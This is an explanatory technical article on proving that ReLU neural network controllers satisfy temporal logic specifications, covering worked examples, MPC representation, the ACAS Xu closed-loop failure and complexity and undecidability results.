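# Provably correct ReLU neural network controllers: verifying learned feedback policies against temporal logic specifications

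## Controllers, ReLU networks and temporal logic

A feedback controller is a rule that sets a machine's inputs from measurements of its current state. A simple example is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heater on or off. Engineers usually derive such rules from a mathematical model of the machine, but a neural network can also learn one from data. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) name aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical fields where neural controllers are common.

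A trained network is a formula with hundreds or thousands of coefficients, and nobody can tell from reading them how the machine it controls will behave. Researchers in control theory and in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, have therefore looked for ways to prove that the machine will do what its designers want, such as reach a destination without hitting anything. Much of this work deals with networks built from one simple function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), with the desired behaviour written in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events in time.

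### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a chemical works or a drone. Its state is a list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, determines what the plant does next. For a drone the list would include position, velocity and orientation. In discrete time the model advances in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the plant is a function f that gives the next state from the present state and the input:

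x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A state-feedback controller, or policy, is a function π that computes the input from the current state, so that u(t) = π(x(t)). Substituting this into the system dynamics gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). The closed loop has no free input, so each starting state determines exactly one sequence of states, called a trajectory.

Real systems are less predictable than this because of wind, friction and modelling errors, and most definitions allow for these. Akinwande and colleagues write the next state as x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + ε)δ. F describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes how the input acts on it, δ is the length of a time step, and ε is a disturbance that may take any value in a fixed set, so one state can have many successors. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) separates process noise, which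 changes the state itself, from measurement noise, which corrupts the sensor reading before the network receives it. It assumes known limits for both kinds of noise but no known distribution.

A plant with a single number as its state will serve as the example throughout. Writing x⁺ for the next state, its rule is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

With no input, the state grows by 20 per cent at every step, so the plant is unstable and the controller has to push the state back towards zero.

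### The network

A feedforward ReLU network computes its output in layers. The first layer multiplies the state x by a weight matrix W₁, adds a bias vector b₁, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. This is written h₁ = relu(W₁x + b₁), where relu(z) = max(0, z) is applied to each entry. The second layer does the same to h₁ with its own weights and biases, and so on to the last layer. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, define their controllers this way and add that the last layer commonly omits the max. A final ReLU would rule out negative control inputs, so a controller that must push in both directions has to omit it.

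The network in the example has one hidden layer with two units:

u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1)

For x below −1, both units output zero and u = 1. Between −1 and 1, only the first unit is active, so u = 1 − (x + 1) = −x. Above 1, both are active, the two x terms cancel, and u = −1. The network therefore computes −x clipped to the interval from −1 to 1, which is what a motor of limited strength would deliver if commanded to apply −x. Every ReLU network likewise divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) shows that two additional ReLU layers can exactly reproduce upper and lower limits on each control input, so a proof method for ReLU networks can also handle actuator limits.

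Substituting the network into the plant gives the closed loop in three pieces:

- x⁺ = 0.2x when |x| ≤ 1
- x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 when x > 1
- x⁺ = 1.2x + 1 when x < −1

From a start at 3, the trajectory runs 2.6, 2.12, 1.544, 0.853, 0.171 and then shrinks by a factor of five at each step. At x = 5, the growth of the plant, 0.2 × 5, exactly equals the largest correction the controller can apply, so the state stays at 5 forever. Near that point the second formula becomes x⁺ − 5 = 1.2(x − 5), so the distance from 5 grows by 20 per cent at each step. A start just below 5 therefore moves down towards zero, while a start at 5.5 moves to 5.6, 5.72, 5.864 and on without limit. By symmetry, every start below −5 diverges too. The example restricts the starting states to |x| ≤ 3, well inside the region from which the controller can bring the state back towards zero.

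### Temporal logic

Designers usually want a controller to satisfy properties of whole trajectories. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977, and it has become a standard way to write such properties. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use with learned robot controllers.

An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single state, such as "the robot is in room A". A labelling function assigns to each state the propositions that are true there, and so turns a trajectory of real numbers into a sequence of labels. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), and with four temporal operators:

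- ○φ, "next φ", is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ, "always φ", is true if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that.

The operators can nest. □◇A, read "always, eventually A", means that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead, so A is visited infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. The formula for this task is □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B.

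The specification for the one-dimensional example is much shorter:

□(|x| ≤ 4) ∧ ◇(|x| ≤ 0.5)

The formula means that the state always stays within 4 of zero and eventually comes within 0.5 of it. The first half is a safety property. A finite piece of trajectory can refute it, because once the state has reached 4.1, nothing later can undo the violation. The second half is a liveness property, which no finite piece of trajectory can refute, since the state might still come within 0.5 of zero later.

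Bounded LTL attaches a range of steps to each temporal operator. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2024) builds it from propositions, "not", "or" and a bounded until, written φ U[k₁,k₂] ψ, which requires ψ to hold at some step from k₁ to k₂. The bounded versions of "eventually" and "always" can be defined from these. The formula □[0,5](|x| ≤ 4) ∧ ◇[0,5](|x| ≤ 0.5) means that the state stays within 4 of zero from step 0 to step 5 and is within 0.5 of zero at one or more of those steps. Six states are enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. The trajectory from x = 3 does, first coming within 0.5 of zero at step 5.

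Co-safe LTL sets no deadline, but satisfaction must be certain after finitely many steps. A formula is co-safe if every infinite trajectory that satisfies it begins with a "good prefix", a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction whatever follows. ◇(A ∧ ◇B), "visit A at some time, and B at the same time or later", is co-safe because nothing the robot does after those visits can undo them. □(|x| ≤ 4) is not co-safe, because a trajectory that has stayed within the bound for finitely many steps could still violate it later. The until operator gives a co-safe variant of the example's formula, (|x| ≤ 4) U (|x| ≤ 0.5), which reads "the state stays within 4 until it comes within 0.5" and places no condition on what happens afterwards.

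LTL only determines whether a trajectory satisfies a formula, while signal temporal logic (STL) also measures the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates it. This margin is called the robustness. STL's propositions are inequalities of the form μ(x) ≥ c, where μ is a real-valued function of the state, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. STL was originally defined for continuous time, but its definitions also apply to discrete steps. For a single inequality, the robustness is μ(x) − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

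In the example, the STL formula □[0,5](4 − |x| ≥ 0) ∧ ◇[0,5](0.5 − |x| ≥ 0) means the same as the bounded formula above. Along the trajectory from 3, the smallest value of 4 − |x| is 1, at the start, and the largest value of 0.5 − |x| is 0.329, at step 5. The robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.329. The formula would still hold if every state on the trajectory shifted by up to that amount. With a deadline of step 4, the largest value of 0.5 − |x| would be 0.5 − 0.853 = −0.353, so the robustness would be −0.353 and the trajectory would violate the formula.

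Reach-avoid, the most common specification in the literature on neural controllers, requires the system to reach a goal set and never enter an unsafe set. As an LTL formula it is □¬unsafe ∧ ◇goal, and the example is a case of it, with |x| > 4 as the unsafe set and |x| ≤ 0.5 as the goal. Papers differ on when trajectories must reach the goal. Sun and Shoukry's 2021 paper lets each trajectory reach it at its own time within T steps, and calls this requirement liveness even though the deadline makes it refutable in finite time. Hu and colleagues, like Everett and colleagues, require every trajectory to be in the goal set at one common final step, so a robot that crosses the goal and drives on can fail their requirement while meeting Sun and Shoukry's. Akinwande and colleagues let the step depend on the starting state, but require the system to be in the goal at that step whatever the disturbances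 have been.

### What a proof covers

"Provably correct" always refers to a range of cases, and the basic claim is that all trajectories from a given set of initial states satisfy the formula. Simulation cannot prove this for the example, because each run covers only one initial state and the interval from −3 to 3 contains infinitely many. However, the closed-loop rule is continuous and increasing in x, so trajectories never overtake one another, and every trajectory that starts between −3 and 3 stays between the one from −3 and the one from 3. Those two never exceed 3 in absolute value and are within 0.171 of zero at step 5, so the formula holds for the whole initial set. Larger networks and plants with several state variables have no such ordering, and this field develops methods to verify them without it.

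A stronger claim also covers every disturbance in a set. Suppose the plant becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where w may take any value between −0.2 and 0.2 at each step. The worst case from 3 is a constant disturbance of 0.2, which gives 2.8, 2.56, 2.272, 1.926, 1.512, 1.014 and 0.417. The formula still holds for every sequence of disturbances, though it can take two steps longer to be satisfied than before. If w can be as large as 0.5, a constant disturbance of that size takes the state from 3 to 3.1, then 3.22, and past 4 at step 7, so the claim is false. Claims of this type involve no probabilities, so an unlikely sequence of disturbances counts as much as a likely one.

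Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no claim here can hold for every possible disturbance. If w is normal with standard deviation 0.5, the next state from 3 has mean 2.6 and lies beyond 4 with probability of about 0.26 per cent. The proof must therefore bound a probability. In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a linear plant with Gaussian noise and call a state (p, k)-safe if the probability of being in an unsafe state k steps later is at most p. This definition covers only step k, so a claim about every step up to k needs a further argument, such as adding the bounds for each step. In the 2024 paper, Sun and Shoukry bound the probability that a trajectory satisfies a whole temporal formula.

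All of these claims rest on the proof's assumptions, the first of which is the plant model. If the true coefficient in the example is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the same network takes the state from 3 to 3.5 and then to 4.25. The formula fails from a starting state of 3 whenever the coefficient is at least 4/3. Manganaris and colleagues consider the dependence on highly accurate, deterministic models a fundamental limitation of many of the methods they survey. One response is to include the error in the model, as Sun and Shoukry did in 2024 by adding to a nominal model a statistical estimate of its error, whose mean and variance depend on the state and the input.

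State feedback also assumes that the controller receives the true state. Suppose the sensor in the example always reads one unit too high. The state moves from −3 to −2.6, −2.12 and −1.544, and eventually settles at −1.25, where the network receives −0.25 and applies an input too weak to move the state closer to zero. The state never comes within 0.5 of zero, even though the plant model and the network are exactly as the proof assumed.

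The remaining assumption is that the formula expresses what the designer wants. Sun and Shoukry (2024) prefer temporal logic to the reward functions of reinforcement learning because an agent can earn a high reward without doing what its designer intended. A formula's precise meaning helps, but the formula can still specify the wrong behavior. "Eventually |x| ≤ 0.5" permits a trajectory that passes near zero once and then moves anywhere within |x| ≤ 4. A designer who wanted the state to stay near zero should have written ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.5). The loop in the example also satisfies this stronger formula, but a proof of the weaker one would not have established that.

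### Proofs about the network alone

Much of the research on verifying neural networks considers a single evaluation of the network, without the plant, and proves that the output has some property for every input in some set. Researchers call such proofs open-loop, and several tools now produce them for large networks. A typical property is the robustness of an image classifier, meaning that no small change to a picture changes its label. STL robustness is a different notion, a margin computed along a trajectory.

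The example shows how little properties of the network alone establish about the loop. Three facts about its network hold for every real number x: the output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, it always pushes x towards zero, and a change in x changes the output by no more than the same amount. A verifier could prove all three, yet the loop still diverges when it starts at x = 5.5. Robustness of the output does not ensure that nearby trajectories stay close either. The network gives the same output, −1, at x = 4.99 and x = 5.01, so it is as robust as a function can be in that neighbourhood, but thirty steps later the trajectories from those two points are at 2.63 and 7.37. Hu and colleagues note more generally that a small perturbation in the loop can greatly change behaviour over time.

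The same gap appeared in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. Its developers first computed the advice as a very large lookup table, which a proposed design compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 ReLU networks. The networks became a popular benchmark for open-loop verification. One property to verify is that the output is a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in closed loop with a model of the two aircraft. They made every assumption favourable: the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed each piece of advice exactly and at once.

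They usually found a collision course, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other, in less than a minute of computation. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a strong candidate for the cause. The jump comes from the way the plant's geometry is represented in the network's input, and a property of the network over a single evaluation would not cover it.

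Operating conditions also mattered. Bak and Tran proved the loop safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, although for a modified controller that rounds the state to a grid before running the networks. They found a collision at 964.1 feet per second when using the original networks. Both results are for a discrete-time model that checks for collisions once a second.

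A closed-loop proof can use open-loop facts, but to be useful it has to keep track of which network output goes with which state. Suppose a verifier has established only that the example's network outputs a value between −1 and 1 when the state is between −3 and 3. Combining that range with the plant puts the next state between −4.6 and 4.6, which overlaps the unsafe set, whereas the true range is −2.6 to 2.6. The bound is loose because it allows a push of +1 at x = 3, where the network always outputs −1. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier reachability methods for this looseness, since a real controller would not apply both of its extreme outputs at every state.

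## Why ReLU networks are used as controllers

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so a verifier can use a formula for the network's output in terms of the state on each piece and avoid loose bounds. Another reason to use ReLU networks as controllers is that they can exactly reproduce the optimal controller for a linear plant with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, which is also piecewise affine.

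### From a network to its affine pieces

A continuous function of the state x is continuous piecewise-affine (CPWA) if its domain splits into finitely many polytopes R₁, R₂, … that overlap only at their boundaries, and the function equals Kᵢx + bᵢ on each Rᵢ. Sun and Shoukry call each Rᵢ a linear region and start from the known result that every ReLU network computes a CPWA function.

An activation pattern specifies which hidden units are active, passing their input through unchanged, and which are inactive, giving zero. For the states that produce a given pattern, the first layer multiplies W₁x + b₁ by a diagonal matrix D₁, which has a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive one. Its output h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁) is therefore affine in x. The second layer's output h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂) is affine in h₁ and so also in x, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output.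 A state produces the pattern if every active unit has a non-negative input and every inactive unit a non-positive one. These inputs are affine in x, so the conditions are linear inequalities, and within a bounded set of states their solutions form a polytope. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns and therefore finitely many regions. The function is continuous because each layer is.

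The network in the running example, u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1), has two hidden units and therefore four patterns:

| Unit with input x + 1 | Unit with input x − 1 | States | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ −1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −x |
| active | active | x ≥ 1 | −1 |
| inactive | active | none | – |

The last pattern would need a state that is at most −1 and at least 1, so the network has only three linear regions.

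If the plant is linear, with x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the closed loop is also CPWA. On the region Rᵢ it is x⁺ = (A + BKᵢ)x + Bbᵢ, which gives the three-piece closed loop in the example. A solver can represent each hidden unit with a binary variable for whether it is active and a few linear inequalities. A training algorithm can also restrict Kᵢ and bᵢ directly, as Sun and Shoukry do when they project a network's weights onto a family of safe controllers.

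### Every CPWA function is a ReLU network

Arora, Basu and colleagues proved the converse in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016): some ReLU network computes any given CPWA function of n variables exactly, with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers. (The brackets mean rounding up.) Their proof uses a theorem that Wang and Sun published in 2005, by which every such function is a sum of terms with plus or minus signs, each term being the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. A hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, because

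max(a, b) = relu(a) − relu(−a) + relu(b − a)

Successive layers can then find the maximum of many numbers by comparing them in pairs and repeating this with the larger number from each pair. In the running example n = 1, so each maximum has two entries, and the network's formula, u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1), already has Wang and Sun's form.

Other researchers conjectured that the logarithmic depth was necessary. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved this by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. They also lowered the general bound to ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) reported a computer search that found networks with two hidden layers for the maximum of up to 12 numbers, and conjectured that two always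 suffice. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved that conjecture in October, in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. Two is the minimum in general, because one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. For a plant with 12 state variables, the bound was four hidden layers in 2016 and still four in 2025, fell to three in July 2026, and is now two.

The result is very new, but Brunck and colleagues give two different proofs, and the proof assistant Lean has checked a formal version of one of them. An AI programming tool wrote that version, and the human authors checked that its definitions and statements matched the paper. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a further construction, also with Lean code.

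Using so few layers can require many units. Zimmermann's network for the maximum of five numbers, the case needed for a plant with four state variables, has 16 units in its first hidden layer and 9,702 in its second. The tournament uses three hidden layers but only 16 units in total. Zimmermann's construction gives only an upper limit, and smaller networks with two hidden layers may exist.

Exactness also depends on which values the weights can take. Brunck and colleagues allow any fractions, while a computer normally stores weights as integers divided by powers of two. They cite a theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, which implies that a network with such stored weights needs at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. For ten numbers this means three hidden layers, so a network with two hidden layers stored in ordinary floating point can only approximate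 the maximum.

### Why optimal control laws have this form

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem. At every sampling time, a computer uses a model of the plant to predict the next N states for different sequences of inputs, where N is called the horizon. It finds the sequence that minimises an objective function while respecting the limits on states and inputs, applies the first input, and starts again from the next measured state. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) treats the standard case, where the plant is linear, the limits are linear inequalities, and the objective is a quadratic function of the states and inputs.

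The running example turns out to be a controller of this kind. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with a horizon of one step, the limit |u| ≤ 1 and the cost 5(x⁺)² + u². Ignoring the limit, the cheapest input is where the derivative of the cost with respect to u is zero:

10(1.2x + u) + 2u = 0, so u = −x

The cost is a parabola in u, so when −x lies outside the limits, the best permitted input is the nearer limit. The optimal law is therefore −x clipped to the interval from −1 to 1, which the two-unit network computes exactly.

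The same reasoning works in general. Call an inequality active if it holds with equality at the optimum. Once the active inequalities are known, the optimal inputs solve linear equations whose right-hand side is affine in x, so the inputs are also affine in x. The states that share a set of active inequalities form a polytope, and there are finitely many sets of active inequalities. In the example, the two inequalities u ≤ 1 and u ≥ −1 give four possible active sets, but both cannot be active at once, which again leaves three regions. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues established the general result in 2002, in *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems*.

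Karg and Lucia used it to show how large a network is sufficient. They write the law for each input as the difference of two convex CPWA functions, which in the example are 1 + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x + 1). Because a convex CPWA function is the maximum of its affine pieces, a network can compute it with n + 1 units per layer and one layer per piece. For a plant with m inputs, the construction uses 2m such networks, after rescaling the states and inputs.

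### The storage problem

Solving an optimisation problem at every sampling time can be too slow for a fast machine with a small processor. Explicit MPC avoids this by computing the whole CPWA law in advance and storing it. The controller then only has to find which region contains the current state and apply that region's formula. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints, and a law with many regions needs a lot of memory and makes the right region slow to find.

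Karg and Lucia measured how much memory a network saves on two simulated plants, each with four state variables and one input. The first plant is two masses connected by springs, with a force acting on one mass. Its explicit law for a horizon of seven steps has 2,317 regions. The second is a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, and its explicit law for a horizon of ten steps has 1,638 regions. They trained networks to imitate these laws, using 25,952 states for the masses and 88,341 for the pendulum, and compared the networks with other approximations over 10,000 simulated runs. The settling time below is the average time a controller takes to bring all states close to zero, relative to the time the exact law takes.

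| Controller | Masses: memory | Masses: settling time | Pendulum: memory | Pendulum: settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact explicit law | 691.9 kB | 1 | 444.7 kB | 1 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 1.93 kB | 1.015 | 4.77 kB | 1.038 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.02 kB | 1.125 | 5.63 kB | 1.060 |
| Regions from a shorter horizon, with refitted formulas | 431.8 kB | 1.020 | 191.5 kB | 1.897 |
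| Third-degree polynomial | 2.00 kB | 1.407 | 2.00 kB | 2.276 |

The deep networks used about 0.3 and 1.1 per cent as much memory as the exact control laws, and the plants took only slightly longer to settle. The network for the masses consists of 247 numbers.

The evidence on speed is weaker. On a cheap microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory, the networks computed a control input in 1.6 and 3.8 milliseconds, well within the sampling times of 500 and 100 milliseconds. But Karg and Lucia did not measure a speed-up, because they did not time the explicit laws on the same chip. They also could not compare the networks with a binary search tree, a standard way to find the right region quickly, because building the tree was intractable for horizons of three steps or more.

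### How depth multiplies the regions

A ReLU network can have many more affine pieces than parameters because each layer reuses the pieces from earlier layers. For example, the function 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each further application to the output doubles the number of affine pieces, so ten hidden layers of two units each can produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. The same 20 units in a single hidden layer could produce at most 21, because each unit adds only one breakpoint.

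Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues extended this kind of count to several inputs in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). For n inputs and M units per layer, their lower bound on the maximum number of regions contains a factor of ⌊M/n⌋ⁿ (M/n rounded down, then raised to the power n) for every hidden layer except the last. With two inputs and ten units per layer, one more layer multiplies the bound by 25 and adds only 110 weights and biases to store.

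Karg and Lucia cite this growth as their main reason for using deep networks, but it explains only some of their results. The pendulum network has four inputs and ten units per layer, so the factor is 2⁴ = 16 per layer, or about a million over five layers. The network that controls the masses has six units per layer, so the factor is 1 and the bound gives no reason to expect it to do well. These counts are also for the best possible weights, and a trained network may have far fewer regions.

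The growth is a disadvantage for verification because a method that examines every region separately could have to check exponentially many as layers are added, even though the network fits into a few kilobytes.

### Choosing the size before training

Karg and Lucia's construction needs the number of pieces in the law, and the direct way to find this number is to compute the law. Ferlez and Shoukry avoid that computation in *AReN* (2020) by using an upper bound on the number of pieces instead. Their algorithm takes a linear plant, its constraints and a quadratic cost, and returns a number of layers and units for which some choice of weights reproduces the MPC law exactly.

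Counting active sets bounds the number of regions without solving the optimisation problem. If the problem has c inequalities, there are 2ᶜ ways to choose which are active, and so at most 2ᶜ regions. This bound can be far higher than the actual number. In the two-mass problem, the force limits alone contribute 14 inequalities over the horizon, which gives 16,384 combinations before counting any limits on the states, while the actual law has 2,317 regions.

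Ferlez and Shoukry's two-level lattice networks use another standard form, in which every CPWA function is written as a maximum of minima of affine functions. The example's law in this form is max(−1, min(1, −x)). The network computes the affine functions first, then the minima, then the maximum, so the number of affine functions and the number of minima determine its size. In *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020), they apply this design to nonlinear plants, where the best law is generally not CPWA. They assume that some controller meets the specification and that its output changes with the state no faster than a known rate. From that rate they bound how many affine functions a CPWA law needs to approximate the controller closely enough. Both papers guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them.

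### Representing a law and learning it

In their smallest example, Karg and Lucia took an MPC law with five regions and two networks large enough, by their theorem, to represent it exactly. They then fitted the weights to 1,000 random states and stopped when the largest error was below 0.001. They consider this an exact representation, but a proof cannot treat it as one. If the controller in the running example reached −0.999 instead of −1, the state beyond which the loop diverges would move from 5 to 4.995, and any safety claim for initial states between those two values would be false.

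The networks for the larger plants were too small for the theorem to apply, and they respected all constraints from fewer starting states than the exact controller did. Out of 10,000 starting states tested for each plant, the network's count was 97.7 per cent of the exact controller's for the masses and 95.1 per cent for the pendulum. A safety proof for the exact controller therefore does not carry over to the network trained to imitate it.

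One remedy Karg and Lucia propose is to replace the network's output at each step with the nearest permitted input that keeps the next state inside a control invariant set. From any state in such a set, some permitted input keeps the plant in the set. The correction guarantees that the modelled plant satisfies its constraints, but computing the set beforehand can be very difficult, and the controller must again solve an optimisation problem at every step, though usually a much smaller one.

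Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh and sigmoid, are also common in control. They can approximate any continuous control law on a bounded set of states, but they cannot exactly reproduce a clipped law like the one in the example. A tanh network's output is an analytic function of the state, and an analytic function that is constant on one interval is constant everywhere.

Proofs about smooth networks are nevertheless possible. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that accepts general nonlinear functions. It encloses each operation between lower and upper affine bounds over a box of states, and splits the box when the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from −1 to 3, the best upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which is 0.75 too high at z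 = 0. Splitting the range at zero removes this error completely, because the unit is affine on each side. For tanh, splitting reduces the error but never removes it. Exact methods need the error to be removed completely, and Li and colleagues note that mixed-integer encodings in particular are tied to piecewise-linear networks. Methods that need only sound bounds can use either type of network.

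## What no algorithm can decide about these systems

Dividing a ReLU network into affine pieces turns many questions about it into finitely many systems of linear inequalities, each of which a computer can solve quickly. But there may be far too many systems to check, and if the loop runs without a time limit, checking finitely many may not be enough. Complexity theory makes both limits precise.

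### A single pass through the network

The basic question about one evaluation of a network, called the reachability problem, is whether any input in one set produces an output in another, where linear inequalities describe both sets. If the second set consists of the forbidden outputs, the network can violate its specification exactly when such an input exists.

This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues claimed the NP-completeness result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim in *Reachability in Simple Neural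 Networks* (2022), but found and repaired mistakes in both halves of the proof.

The first half has to show that every "yes" has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the offending input, since running the network once will check it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they gave no reason why those numbers should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit. Once the pattern is known, the network is affine, so the rest is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution that is short to write down, which also supplies the missing argument.

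The second half has to show that the problem is as hard as any in NP. The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. In Sälzer and Lange's simplest version, each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For each variable the network adds

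relu(½ − xᵢ) + relu(xᵢ − ½)

to its output. This sum is the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. For each clause the network subtracts a penalty. The penalty for "A or B or not C" is relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the inputs make all three parts false and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. With n variables, the output can equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero, which means that the inputs satisfy the formula. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output ever equals n/2 could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

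This network has one hidden layer and one output. A formula with four variables and three clauses needs only 11 hidden units. In the original proof, Katz and colleagues also tried to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the part of the network meant to do this accepted values in between. They corrected this in a 2021 journal version, though Sälzer and Lange note that the gap in the first half remained. The problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

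### What this means for small controllers

NP-hardness concerns how the running time grows across all networks, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Trying every activation pattern means solving up to 2ᴺ linear programs for N units, which is about a thousand for 10 units, a billion for 30 and 10³⁰ for 100. A computer could check every pattern for a controller with a few tens of units, but with hundreds of units a practical method has to rule out most patterns without examining each one.

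The networks in the proof also need one input for every variable in the formula, while a controller has only as many inputs as the plant has state variables. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. Fifty such boundaries divide a four-dimensional space into at most 251,176 regions, although 50 units have about 10¹⁵ possible on/off patterns. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of units.

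The feedback loop removes much of this advantage. Running a controller for T steps applies the network T times in sequence, like a network T times as deep, and each step can multiply the number of regions.

### How a closed loop runs a computer program

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly in finite time. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this by building a closed loop that imitates a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer whose memory consists of two counters, c₀ and c₁, each holding a whole number of any size from zero up. Its program is a numbered list of instructions of four kinds:

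- INC adds one to a counter.
- DEC subtracts one from a counter, unless it is already zero.
- JZ jumps to a given line if a counter is zero, and otherwise moves on to the next line.
- STOP ends the program.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it ever reaches STOP.

The state of the closed loop is the machine's full configuration (p, c₀, c₁), where p is the current line number. The plant is x⁺ = u, so the network's output becomes the next state. The network computes the next configuration from the current one in three stages.

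First, it finds the current line. For each line ℓ it computes h = relu(p − ℓ + 1) and then a = relu(h − 2·relu(h − 1)). If p is a whole number, a is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 otherwise.

Second, each line has a small group of units that carries out the line's instruction if a = 1 and returns the state unchanged if a = 0. To increase c₀, the group adds a to both c₀ and p. To decrease it, the group replaces c₀ with relu(c₀ − a) and adds a to p. For a jump that depends on whether c₀ is zero, the group uses relu(a − c₀), which equals 1 exactly when this is the current line and c₀ = 0. In a slightly simplified form of the construction, it adds a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1) · relu(a − c₀) to p, which takes p to the jump's destination ℓ′ if c₀ is zero and to the next line otherwise.

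Third, the network adds up the results from all the groups. A program of k lines has k − 1 groups, because STOP does not need one. All but one return the old state, so the network subtracts k − 2 copies of the old state to get the new one. At the STOP line, however, every group returns the old state, so the loop stays where it is.

Here is a five-line program:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | add one to c₀ |
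| 1 | if c₀ is zero, jump to line 4 |
| 2 | subtract one from c₀ |
| 3 | if c₁ is zero, jump to line 1 |
| 4 | STOP |

Starting from (0, 0, 0), the closed loop passes through (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and reaches line 4 at (4, 0, 0). If line 2 added one instead of subtracting one, c₀ would never return to zero and the loop would never reach line 4. This is easy to see in such a short program, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether the loop reaches p = k − 1, because such an algorithm would also solve the problem that Minsky showed to be unsolvable.

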